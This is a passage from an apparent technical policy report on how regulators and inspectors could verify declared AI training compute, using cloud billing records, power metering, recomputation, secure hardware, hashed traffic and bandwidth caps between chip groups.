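Training after pretraining can push a model over the threshold if it is already close. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for R1, its reasoning model, on this later training. With the same split, a model pretrained with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

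If a training job is above the threshold, the model usually is too, since further training only adds to the total. But a job below the threshold may belong to a model that is above it. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at one provider, then trains it with another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a second provider. Each provider would correctly conclude that its job was below 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵.

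The second provider might notice the transfer of a saved copy of the model before the job started, but the size of the copy doesn't show how much compute went into training it.

A single job can also run at several sites at once. Each site's operator would then see only some of the chips, although regular gradient traffic to another site would be a sign that the job was larger. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers will train continuously, updating a model without clear breaks between runs, so the observer would have to keep a running total of compute for each model.

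Adding up all of a customer's compute leads to the opposite error, overestimating the model's training compute. Suppose a developer runs ten experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each before a final run of 6 × 10²⁴. The customer's total is 1.6 × 10²⁵. But if the experiments only taught the developer which settings to use, the Commission's rules exclude them, and the model stays below the threshold.

The final run may also include discarded work. If training goes badly, a developer may return to an earlier saved copy and continue with different settings. The guidelines' list of exclusions doesn't mention work discarded this way, but Erben and colleagues recommended leaving it out. In the 20,000-chip example, the developer would have to discard more than half of the run to bring even the lowest estimate below 10²⁵ FLOP. If a run were closer to the threshold, excluding a few discarded days could bring it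 below.

Developers sometimes combine the parameters of several separately trained models into one. The Commission requires them to include the compute used to train all the combined parameters. In a provider's records, the training runs would look like unrelated jobs, because the models exchange no gradients while they train.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A job of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be well below the threshold for a new model, but could trigger the full set of duties if it modified another company's model.

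California's law has no one-third rule. It counts compute from the original training run together with compute from changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which leaves some doubt about whether a company that modifies another company's model must also count the compute already used to train it. Under either law, an observer would need to know which saved copy a job started from and who trained that copy, and traffic records don't contain that information.

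## Proposals for checking declared compute

A regulator applying a compute threshold will usually start with a figure declared by the developer. Researchers have proposed many ways for an outsider to check it, from reading a cloud provider's billing records to repeating part of the training run. Checks that can establish more generally require the developer to reveal more information.

### Billing records

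Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers make the first check. They define compute accounting as estimating how much compute a customer uses to run one or more jobs on a particular cluster. Workload classification is the separate task of identifying what kind of jobs these are, such as pretraining, fine-tuning or answering users' queries.

In the simplest version, the provider makes a hardware-based estimate from its billing records, which customers can hardly falsify, and uses it to find the few customers who could have crossed a threshold. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. Based on the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, about 38,000 would be enough at that utilization, so a provider that used 60,000 as a cut-off could miss some customers.

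The provider would then look more closely at the customers who remain. It would verify their identity, ask what they are using the chips for, and compare their answers with technical data such as power use and traffic between machines. If an automatic classifier could not classify a job with confidence, staff would follow up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, describes this approach as the most immediately available option because providers already collect much of the data.

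Large pretraining jobs should be fairly easy to recognize because they use tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, the chips communicate in regular patterns, and they exchange little data with the internet. In published tests on a dataset from a university cluster, classifiers reached 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart. Heim and colleagues warn that accuracy in practice could be lower, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves and used few kinds of hardware. Even an error rate of 5% might be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A classifier also identifies only the type of job, so the provider still has to estimate the compute.

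Heim and colleagues would treat the result as an upper bound even if the provider measured utilization with chip counters, because some operations may have contributed nothing to the model. They recommend recording the rate of compute as well as the total, because a developer who trains a model at several providers in turn would still use an unusually large number of chips at each.

### Showing that too little compute is left

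*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that an inspector only has to show that a cluster's unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run, not explain everything the cluster has done.

Suppose an operator has 20,000 H100s for sixty days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. With 16-bit arithmetic and 60% utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 4.7 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for at least 24.1 million, or 84% of the total, there isn't enough left for an undeclared run of that size. The required share rises with the size of the cluster. An operator with 200,000 chips would have to account for more than 98% of its chip-hours, which leaves much less room for errors in the accounting.

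Some evidence can show what the chips were doing, such as successfully rerunning part of a declared job, while other evidence shows only what they were not doing. For example, a group of chips that can't exchange gradients with other groups fast enough can't be taking part in a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart use recomputation to illustrate a weakness of positive evidence. An operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, counting repeated work. An inspector who measured the chips' operations would find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained. The extra 50% in this example is on the high side, since repeating the whole forward pass adds only a third. Showing that the chips could not have been used in a large run avoids the problem, because it doesn't involve counting operations.

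Scher and Thiergart also rate the feasibility of many kinds of checks and estimate how long each would take to develop. The ratings are rough judgments, and Scher and Thiergart assume that the inspector faces a well-resourced state.

| Signal or method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a job | Low | Under 1 year |
| Numerical precision | Low | Under 1 year |
| Network traffic inside servers | Medium | Under 1 year |
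| Chip utilization | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Power draw | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Changes to the model's parameters in memory | Medium | Under 3 years |
| Accounting for all chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Comparison with recordings of approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared job | Medium | 1 to 5 years |

Scher and Thiergart give the number of chips a low rating because they have in mind a treaty between rival states, where one government might control every job in its country. Job size is much more informative for a domestic regulator, because a cloud provider has many independent customers. They give traffic inside servers a medium rating but doubt that it can distinguish training from answering queries, because both divide the work among a server's chips. They list traffic between servers mainly as something to cap, and they give the cap a high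 rating. They don't propose using this traffic to estimate a model's size.

In comparison with recordings, an inspector first gets temporary access to the operator's code, confirms that the chips are doing approved work, and records their power draw and network activity. After that, the inspector needs only outside measurements, and returns to the code if these stop matching the recordings. This avoids a common problem with classifiers, which may have been trained on data from different chips and software than those they are applied to.

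### Estimates from power sensors

Baker and colleagues consider how an inspector could use sensors outside the chips, mainly power meters. They describe three ways to compare a cluster's actual use with its declared use. All three depend on a separate check that the declared work took place.

The simplest uses the meters only to count the hours in which chips were active. The inspector then works out how many chip-hours the declared training needed:

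chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

The inspector has to assume a high utilization, because assuming a low one would overestimate the time the declared job needed. For example, the customer with 8,192 H100s for sixty days declares 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At an assumed utilization of 50%, the chips could have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so about 4 × 10²⁴ remains unexplained, which is too little for a second run above the EU's threshold.

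An honest but inefficient developer would fail the same test. If the job ran at only 20% utilization, which was the average on some of Nvidia's own clusters, the developer would declare 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would leave 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, more than the job itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could help such developers improve their software, perhaps with compensation, or could assume a utilization achievable in practice.

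In the second approach, the inspector estimates how many operations the chips performed and compares this with the number the declared model required. To allow for recomputation, Baker and colleagues propose a cap on hardware FLOP per model FLOP, which developers would agree not to exceed. If the customer's job repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to do 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of required work, a ratio of 1.33.

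A cap of 1.33 would allow this job, but if another job of the same size used no recomputation, an inspector who allowed for the full ratio would overlook up to 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work. A cap of 1 would prevent this by banning recomputation, but it would make training considerably less efficient.

Getting the number of operations from a power reading is harder. In principle, the inspector multiplies the energy used by the operations per joule, but that figure depends on the number format, how far data has to travel, the clock speed, the temperature and even the values being multiplied. Baker and colleagues think an inspector may only be able to say that the energy fits one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were answering queries.

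Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much this matters. They divided a machine's energy use into three parts:

energy = energy for declared work + energy for undeclared work + overhead

The meter shows only total energy use, so if the inspector isn't sure how much energy the declared work and the overhead should take, some of the total could come from undeclared work. Researchers measured the range of each quantity on Nvidia A100s and calculated the most undeclared compute that the readings could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

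With power readings alone, the upper limit on undeclared work was 1.16 times the machine's capacity. It can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster number format. The limit is cautious, but the researchers also constructed a case in which undeclared work using at least 0.41 of capacity went unnoticed. With much more information, including the ability to repeat the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit fell to 0.059 of capacity.

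If the same shares applied to 8,192 H100s over sixty days, power readings alone would leave up to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP unaccounted for, several times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The best case would leave only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5.9% of the cluster's capacity. But even that limit would be too loose for a cluster of about 33,000 H100s, where 5.9% of capacity over sixty days would reach the EU's threshold. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, so a real inspector would probably do somewhat worse.

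In Baker and colleagues' third approach, the inspector checks that each chip's power or traffic follows the pattern expected for the declared work and counts the chip-hours that match, instead of counting operations. This is close to Scher and Thiergart's comparison with recordings, which Kimpson (2026) tested on one Nvidia H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson fitted a program to the chip's current while the chip was idle or answering queries, without any examples of training. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 periods of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

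That rate is low for one chip, but separate monitors on 8,192 chips would together produce more than 900 false alarms an hour. An inspector could reduce the number by responding only when many monitors raise an alarm together, as they should if a large training job starts. The recordings of approved work also have to be complete. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. The test used a model with only 168 million parameters, and it identified the kind of work but did not measure the amount.

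Metering a whole data center takes much less equipment but gives less information. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the rhythm of training steps and follows it as it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings at only two per second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

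The program searched for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Steps took about 6 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B and 20 seconds for DeepSeek-V3, so the program would have to search for longer cycles to find the steps of such runs. As with network traffic, other work with a regular cycle can cause false alarms, and the cycle doesn't show how large the model is or how much compute the run has used.

### Repeating part of the run

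An inspector can get much stronger evidence by repeating some of the training. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023, which both Erben et al. and Scher and Thiergart describe. The chips would log their activity, and the developer would save copies of the model's parameters at different points in the run, along with the data and settings. An inspector would pick a few short segments, load the parameters from the start of each, repeat the training steps, and check that the result matches the next saved copy.

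This confirms the parameter count, the batch size and the architecture directly. The inspector can then calculate total compute from the declared number of steps without guessing the utilization or how many bytes each parameter adds to the traffic. The method also works for mixture-of-experts models, because the inspector can see how many experts each token uses.

The inspector has to repeat only a small sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a formula for random checks. If a share f of the records is false, k checks will find at least one false record with probability

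1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. In the 8,192-chip example, repeating 3,200 of the 864,000 steps would take about 44,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of the original run. A cluster of 512 similar chips could do this in under four days.

Storage would be a larger burden. To repeat a step exactly, the inspector needs both the parameters and the optimizer state, which together take about 4.8 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters at 12 bytes per parameter. The developer can't know in advance which steps the inspector will choose, so it would have to save many copies or let the inspector choose only among the steps that follow a save. The repeated step may also give slightly different results because rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers, so the inspector needs the same software and settings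 or a rule for how much difference to accept.

Secrecy is the main obstacle, because the inspector's cluster would receive the parameters, code and training data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data center that both sides trust to release only the result of the check. They note that such a facility might need new hardware or very strict physical security, and estimate that the method is one to five years away. Repeating a declared run also can't show that the developer declared every run, so the inspector still has to account for the remaining chip-hours.

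### Secure processors and hashed traffic

Some proposals would produce records that an operator can't easily alter. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), for example, would place a secure processor beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Scher and Thiergart, the processor could count the chip's operations, save its memory contents, and control which other chips it communicates with.

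A count for each chip wouldn't give a model's training compute, because the same chip may work on several models. The processors could instead attach signed operation counts to the data that chips send each other. Each chip would add its own work to the counts it receives, with safeguards against counting the same work twice, and the finished model would come with a signed total. This would measure total FLOP much more directly than network traffic can, although the count would include recomputation. Scher and Thiergart estimate that FlexHEGs would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would have to produce the new hardware in large numbers, and both sides would have to trust it.

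Taps on the links between chips would need less new hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest using them to record the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work. A tap could reveal several things that flow records don't, such as whether a message holds gradients, parameters or tokens. But in a fully sharded job, the chips send each other the model's parameters in every step, so a complete recording would contain the model. Baker and colleagues list analyzing such recordings as one of the field's unsolved problems.

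*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes to protect the content with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and the data can't be recovered from the hash. A gateway at the edge of the data center would hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspector could pick a hash and ask the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and compare the results.

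The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable, would give the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator could confirm that it contains only hashes. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They haven't yet tested the design on hardware, and they leave repeating the computation to other work.

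This gateway would help an inspector establish which inputs and outputs belong to declared work. The inspector couldn't use it to estimate a model's size from gradient traffic, because gradients normally stay inside the data center. Measuring the training would require taps on the internal network or another way to account for the chips' time.

### Checks under the EU's AI Act

Erben and colleagues devote a chapter of their study to checking compute under the AI Act. The study does not represent the Commission's official position. It treats two problems separately: a developer might report too little compute, or might not report a model at all.

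For declared models, the regulator could ask for both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and compare them. A third estimate could come from the energy used in training, which developers have to document. For example, if each of the 8,192 H100s draws 700 watts, the chips alone would use about 8.3 gigawatt-hours in sixty days of training. If the developer declared half that much energy, the figure would be hard to reconcile with the declared chip-hours.

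Erben and colleagues suggest that estimates more than ten times apart would be evidence of non-compliance. This test is very loose, since the two methods normally agree to within a factor of two. Estimates of 4 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would pass even though they are on opposite sides of the legal threshold. A regulator would have good reason to ask questions about a much smaller gap. The comparison is easy to make because the Act lets the regulator request the necessary documents. But all the figures come from the developer, who could pass by submitting false figures that are consistent with each other.

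The regulator could get independent figures by asking cloud providers what type of job a customer ran and how much compute it used, following the approach of Heim and colleagues. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but legally difficult, because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof.

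To find undeclared models, the regulator first has to know who could have trained one. Providers could be required to identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, much as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering. The regulator could also keep a map of large clusters, based on public announcements, reports from chip sellers, satellite images and energy use. Most chip sellers and clusters are outside the EU, so this would face the same legal limits. Erben and colleagues would reserve more intrusive monitoring for developers the regulator suspects of persistent fraud.

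A regulator could also roughly estimate training compute from the finished model's scores on standard tests, since performance generally improves with compute. This might reveal that a powerful model's declared compute is implausibly low. But training methods keep improving, and a developer with an especially efficient method could appear to have used more compute than it did. The chapter also recommends protecting employees who report violations, which could help with both declared and undeclared models.

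### Usefulness and secrecy of passive estimates

None of these proposals tests whether an observer can recover a model's parameter count or total training FLOP from a real job's network traffic, and no one appears to have published such a test. LLMPrism recovered only the layout and step period. The closest test of total compute is the one on A100s, but it used power instead of traffic, and power alone set only a weak limit on compute.

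Supporters of passive estimates can reply that a rough figure is often enough to start an inquiry. If a developer declares 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the estimate from the provider's records is 3 × 10²⁵, the regulator has good reason to ask for documents, even if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. The data already exists, collecting it doesn't slow training, and the provider doesn't have to look at the customer's code. Repeating parts of a run gives far better evidence, but a regulator could hardly do it for every large customer.

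Critics object that an operator may disguise or divide its work, so good results on jobs whose operators cooperate don't show that a method would catch a determined violator. This matters a great deal for a treaty between rivals, but less for a provider checking whether an ordinary customer has overlooked a legal duty or made an arithmetic mistake, such as the miscounted operations that Nvidia found in its own training software.

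The other main objection is confidentiality. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that collecting and analyzing some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data, and they want providers to state clearly what they collect and how they use it. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the architecture and parameters of neural networks from physical signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. A flow record is much less detailed because it combines the traffic of many tokens.

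A successful traffic estimate would reveal details that developers keep secret and competitors would want to know, such as a model's parameter count, its batch size and how the developer divides the model among chips. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods and use of compute. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and give too much power to whoever controls the verification. They would limit checks to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

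To check a compute threshold, the provider could report only the chips, the hours and whether the chips worked on a single job. Sending the regulator the parameter count and step period as well would expose details of the developer's model without making the compute total more accurate. If the estimated range included the threshold, the regulator could ask the developer for its measured utilization, and request access to code or parameters only if the answer didn't fit the records.

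## Bandwidth caps that rule out large training runs

The estimates so far all start from the traffic a job produces. An inspector can instead divide a data center's chips into groups, cap the bandwidth between groups, and calculate the largest training run that the cap allows. Chips inside a group keep their fast links, so they can still answer users' queries.

### An upper bound instead of an estimate

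Suppose each group of chips is large enough to hold one replica of a model. If several groups train the model together, each has to send its gradients and receive the combined result in every step. With N parameters, q bytes per gradient and a cap of C bytes per second in each direction, the step period has a minimum:

T ≥ N × q / C

Under a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, sending the 16-bit gradients for one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model takes at least 6.5 million seconds, or 75 days. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.1 million steps.

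The groups can complete at most R/T steps in a running time of R seconds, and each step takes 6 × N × B FLOP, where B is the batch size in tokens. Using the minimum step period gives

training compute ≤ 6 × B × C × R / q

The parameter count cancels out, because a larger model needs more compute per step but also more time to send its gradients. With Llama's batch of 16.8 million tokens, the limit for sixty days is 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than a single step requires. The inspector has to assume a maximum batch size, since a larger batch means more compute for each gradient exchange.

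Each group could also train a model on its own. A group of 128 H100s running at its 8-bit peak for sixty days would perform 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and would need 15 months to reach that threshold. Real jobs run slower, so the inspector can treat these figures as upper bounds on compute without knowing the utilization or the precision.

An estimate can be wrong in either direction, but an upper bound only has to avoid being too low. For example, Meta's job probably sent about 6 bytes per parameter in each step, so an observer who assumed 2 bytes would have estimated a model three times too large. An inspector who assumed 2 bytes when setting a cap would err safely, because the real job would run at a third of the speed the bound allows. The inspector also doesn't need to know which chips form a replica.

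The bound still depends on three premises. The cap has to cover every link between groups, including any the operator hasn't declared. The inspector has to know how many chips each group contains and how fast they are. Training across groups also has to require some minimum amount of communication, which is a weaker premise than that replicas exchange every gradient once per step.

### From fixed sets to network equipment

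The idea comes from research on export controls. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) examined technical safeguards that could exempt some chips from US export restrictions. One proposal was the "fixed set", a group of chips with fast links to one another but very little bandwidth to anything outside. A buyer could use each set for small jobs but couldn't easily combine many sets into a training cluster.

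*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. The manufacturer would authorize each chip to connect only to the others in its set. The chips would check for unauthorized changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any. The main practical difficulty is maintenance, because chips in large clusters often fail and the operator needs a secure way to replace them.

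O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of other chips before exchanging data and connects only to a permitted number of them. A regulator could change that number after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues leave open what group size and bandwidth would be right. Fixed sets have since appeared in policy proposals, including rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which lists them as a possible way to enforce export restrictions.

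US export rules had already used a chip's link speed as a criterion. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rules put too much weight on link speed, partly because manufacturers could understate it or make it adjustable. Moderately slower links don't prevent large training runs, as DeepSeek showed by training V3 on H800s. A cap meant to rule out training has to be thousands of times tighter, and someone has to check that it is in place.

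Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network so that it would also work with chips already installed. Special equipment would connect each group at either a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, or a very low one, such as 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and security cameras would check the setting. An operator could restore the normal speed fairly easily if a later agreement allowed large training runs, but also if its government abandoned the existing agreement.

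### How Scher and Thiergart calculated a cap

Scher and Thiergart based their example on Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 H100s, the number of chips that held one replica of the model in most of Meta's pretraining. They assumed that each group sends and receives one full set of 16-bit gradients per step. A set is about 810 gigabytes, so with a step of 6.2 seconds, each group needs 131 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction.

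Answering queries takes far less bandwidth than training, because a group of chips only has to exchange text with the outside. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any token. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of input per second. At that rate, 128 chips could read 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, per second. Generating answers is slower and needs only about 17 kilobytes per second. The gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the queries.

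To allow for training methods that communicate less, Scher and Thiergart then divided the training figure by 10,000, which gives 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second in each direction, which is about 50% more than the queries need and about 100 times less than the reduced training figure. Under this cap, even if training communicated 10,000 times less, a step that took Meta 6.2 seconds would take about 11 minutes, and Llama's 1.1 million steps would take more than 22 years.

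Scher and Thiergart present these rough numbers as an illustration. They consider the allowance a large source of error. Multiplying the throughput of 16 chips by eight is another, because larger groups may process more text per chip.

A cap also has to rule out pipelines that run across groups, where the groups exchange a list of numbers for each token instead of gradients. For a model 5,000 numbers wide, at 16 bits per number, a cap of 125 kilobytes per second allows 12.5 tokens per second, while Meta's cluster processed about 2.7 million. However, a model spread over 128 groups could be 128 times as large as Llama and need 128 times as much compute per token, so it would process fewer tokens per second even without a cap. Training would still be more than 1,000 times slower with the cap than without it, a much narrower margin than the roughly million-fold one for uncompressed gradients.

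Under the cap, loading Llama's parameters into a group would take 75 days, the same as the minimum step period, because parameters and gradients take up the same space. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, loading would take about 16 seconds. The inspector would have to keep these periods short, since the groups could also use them to exchange gradients.

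### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in 2026 on their two servers with two A100s each. A program on each server reported its traffic to a central database, which raised an alert if the traffic exceeded a threshold.

Training traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, both for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and for a mixture-of-experts model. Answering text queries used about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to the limit, with peaks of around 700 kilobytes per second at one request every two seconds. Generating short videos caused less traffic because the chips spent longer computing between transfers.

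Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 megabyte per second for this setup and an alert if more than 2 gigabytes cross the link in an hour. The alert is stricter than the cap for sustained traffic, since 2 gigabytes per hour is an average of 0.56 megabytes per second. A service that generated images continuously at the observed peak rate would stay below the cap but set off the alert.

Under the cap, sending one set of 16-bit gradients for the 8-billion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours. A run of 400 steps, the length of one of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, would take at least 74 days. They conclude that such a cap would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report results only for monitoring and alerts, not for a run slowed by an enforced cap.

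Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't give the number of training steps, so their data can't be used to test the volume formula for sharded training. One run of the 8-billion-parameter model transferred more than 10 terabytes between the servers. By the formula, each server should send about 36 gigabytes per step at 16 bits, so 10 terabytes would be about 280 steps, or 140 if the total counts both directions.

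The experiment leaves many questions about real data centers unanswered. Its models fit on one or two chips, while companies often spread a model over dozens of chips in many servers to answer queries. Those servers exchange much more than text, so they would all have to be in the same group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also didn't test weather simulations or the many small experiments that AI developers run, some of which might exceed the cap for legitimate reasons.

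Security is a bigger problem because the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also watches only the main network connection and the links inside each server, not separate management networks. An upper bound doesn't hold if traffic can cross unmonitored links. A real system would therefore need secure hardware and a complete inventory of connections.

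### How high to set the cap

A cap that suits one group of chips may be far too tight or too loose for another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on a group of 72 recent chips. If each chip handles 10,000 tokens per second and each token takes 2 bytes, the group needs 1.4 megabytes per second to answer queries, which is 11 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 for a larger group of older chips. Training the same model with ten-second steps would take about 134 gigabytes per second in each direction, still nearly 100,000 times as much as answering queries.

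Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design from a company working on AI verification, starts by estimating the most traffic a legitimate service could need. It considers a rack of 72 GB200s that can read at most 450,000 tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 1.8 megabytes per second of plain text, or 5 to 6 megabytes with encryption and other overhead. Queries with many images could raise this to between 30 and 60 megabytes. The company recommends a cap of 125 megabytes per second, averaged over a minute, so that honest operators would never notice it.

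| Proposal | Capped group | Traffic for answering queries | Cap in each direction | Cap per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 85 kilobytes per second | 125 kilobytes per second | 1 kilobyte per second |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 10 kilobytes per second for text, peaks of 700 for images | 1 megabyte per second | 500 kilobytes per second |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 5 to 6 megabytes per second for text, up to 60 with images | 125 megabytes per second | 1,700 kilobytes per second |

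The loosest of these caps is almost ten times the 13.1 megabytes per second that Scher and Thiergart wanted to rule out for a model of Llama's size. Lucid Computing aims more narrowly to prevent the training of models about ten times as large as today's largest. It assumes a 60-trillion-parameter model, which would need 480 terabytes of memory during training. A rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, so one replica would take at least 36 racks working together over the capped links. The design also sends each query to a randomly chosen rack, which makes it hard for one rack to pass data to another.

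Lucid Computing estimates that the restrictions would make training such a model take at least 350 times as long. The calculation assumes ideal conditions for the developer, such as no failures and no time lost to coordination, so the estimate is meant as a minimum. But the figures come from an AI-generated analysis, and the company hasn't yet built the system. The analysis also assumes an 8-bit peak of about 10,000 trillion FLOP per second for each GB200, twice the rate implied by the 16-bit figure that Pedersen and colleagues give. With the lower peak, unrestricted training would be slower, so the slowdown from the cap could be about half as large.

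### What a cap leaves possible

A cap doesn't affect training inside a single group. At 40% utilization and 16 bits, 128 H100s would perform 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP in sixty days, which is above the European Commission's lower threshold for general-purpose models. A rack of 72 GB200s, which are faster chips, could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over five months at its full 4-bit peak. Real training would take considerably longer, but an inspector who wanted a firm upper bound would have to choose smaller groups or limit how long a job can run.

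Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a cap may not prevent reinforcement learning, because generating text can be most of the work. A cap would still slow the weight transfers. In Yao and He's run, where training stayed inside one server, each 260-gigabyte transfer would take 24 days at 125 kilobytes per second and three days at 1 megabyte per second. At 125 megabytes per second it would take 35 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for a whole cycle without a cap. The two tighter caps would make such a run impractical, while the loosest would slow it by a factor of two or three.

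Fine-tuning can also need much less bandwidth than pretraining. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention LoRA, a common method that trains only a small fraction of the weights, so the chips have far fewer gradients to exchange. They leave open whether a cap would prevent it.

Scher and Thiergart raise a related problem with synthetic data. If developers start spending most of their compute on generating training data, a cap will not limit most of that work. A data center with a perfectly enforced cap could still generate private data for a model trained elsewhere, and so contribute a large share of the compute that the Commission counts.

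A bandwidth cap could make compute accounting much easier under an agreement about large pretraining runs. If 180,000 of an operator's 200,000 H100s were in capped groups of 128, the inspector could examine only the other 20,000. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP in sixty days, the operator would then have to account for 84% of the chip-hours on those 20,000, instead of more than 98% of the chip-hours on all 200,000.

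A cap also reveals less about a developer's work than passive estimates do. The inspector only needs to know how much data leaves each group, and the operator can encrypt the content, so model size, batch size and layout can stay secret. But a developer that trains large models has to leave some chips uncapped, and the inspector still has to estimate the compute for those chips or check the developer's figures.
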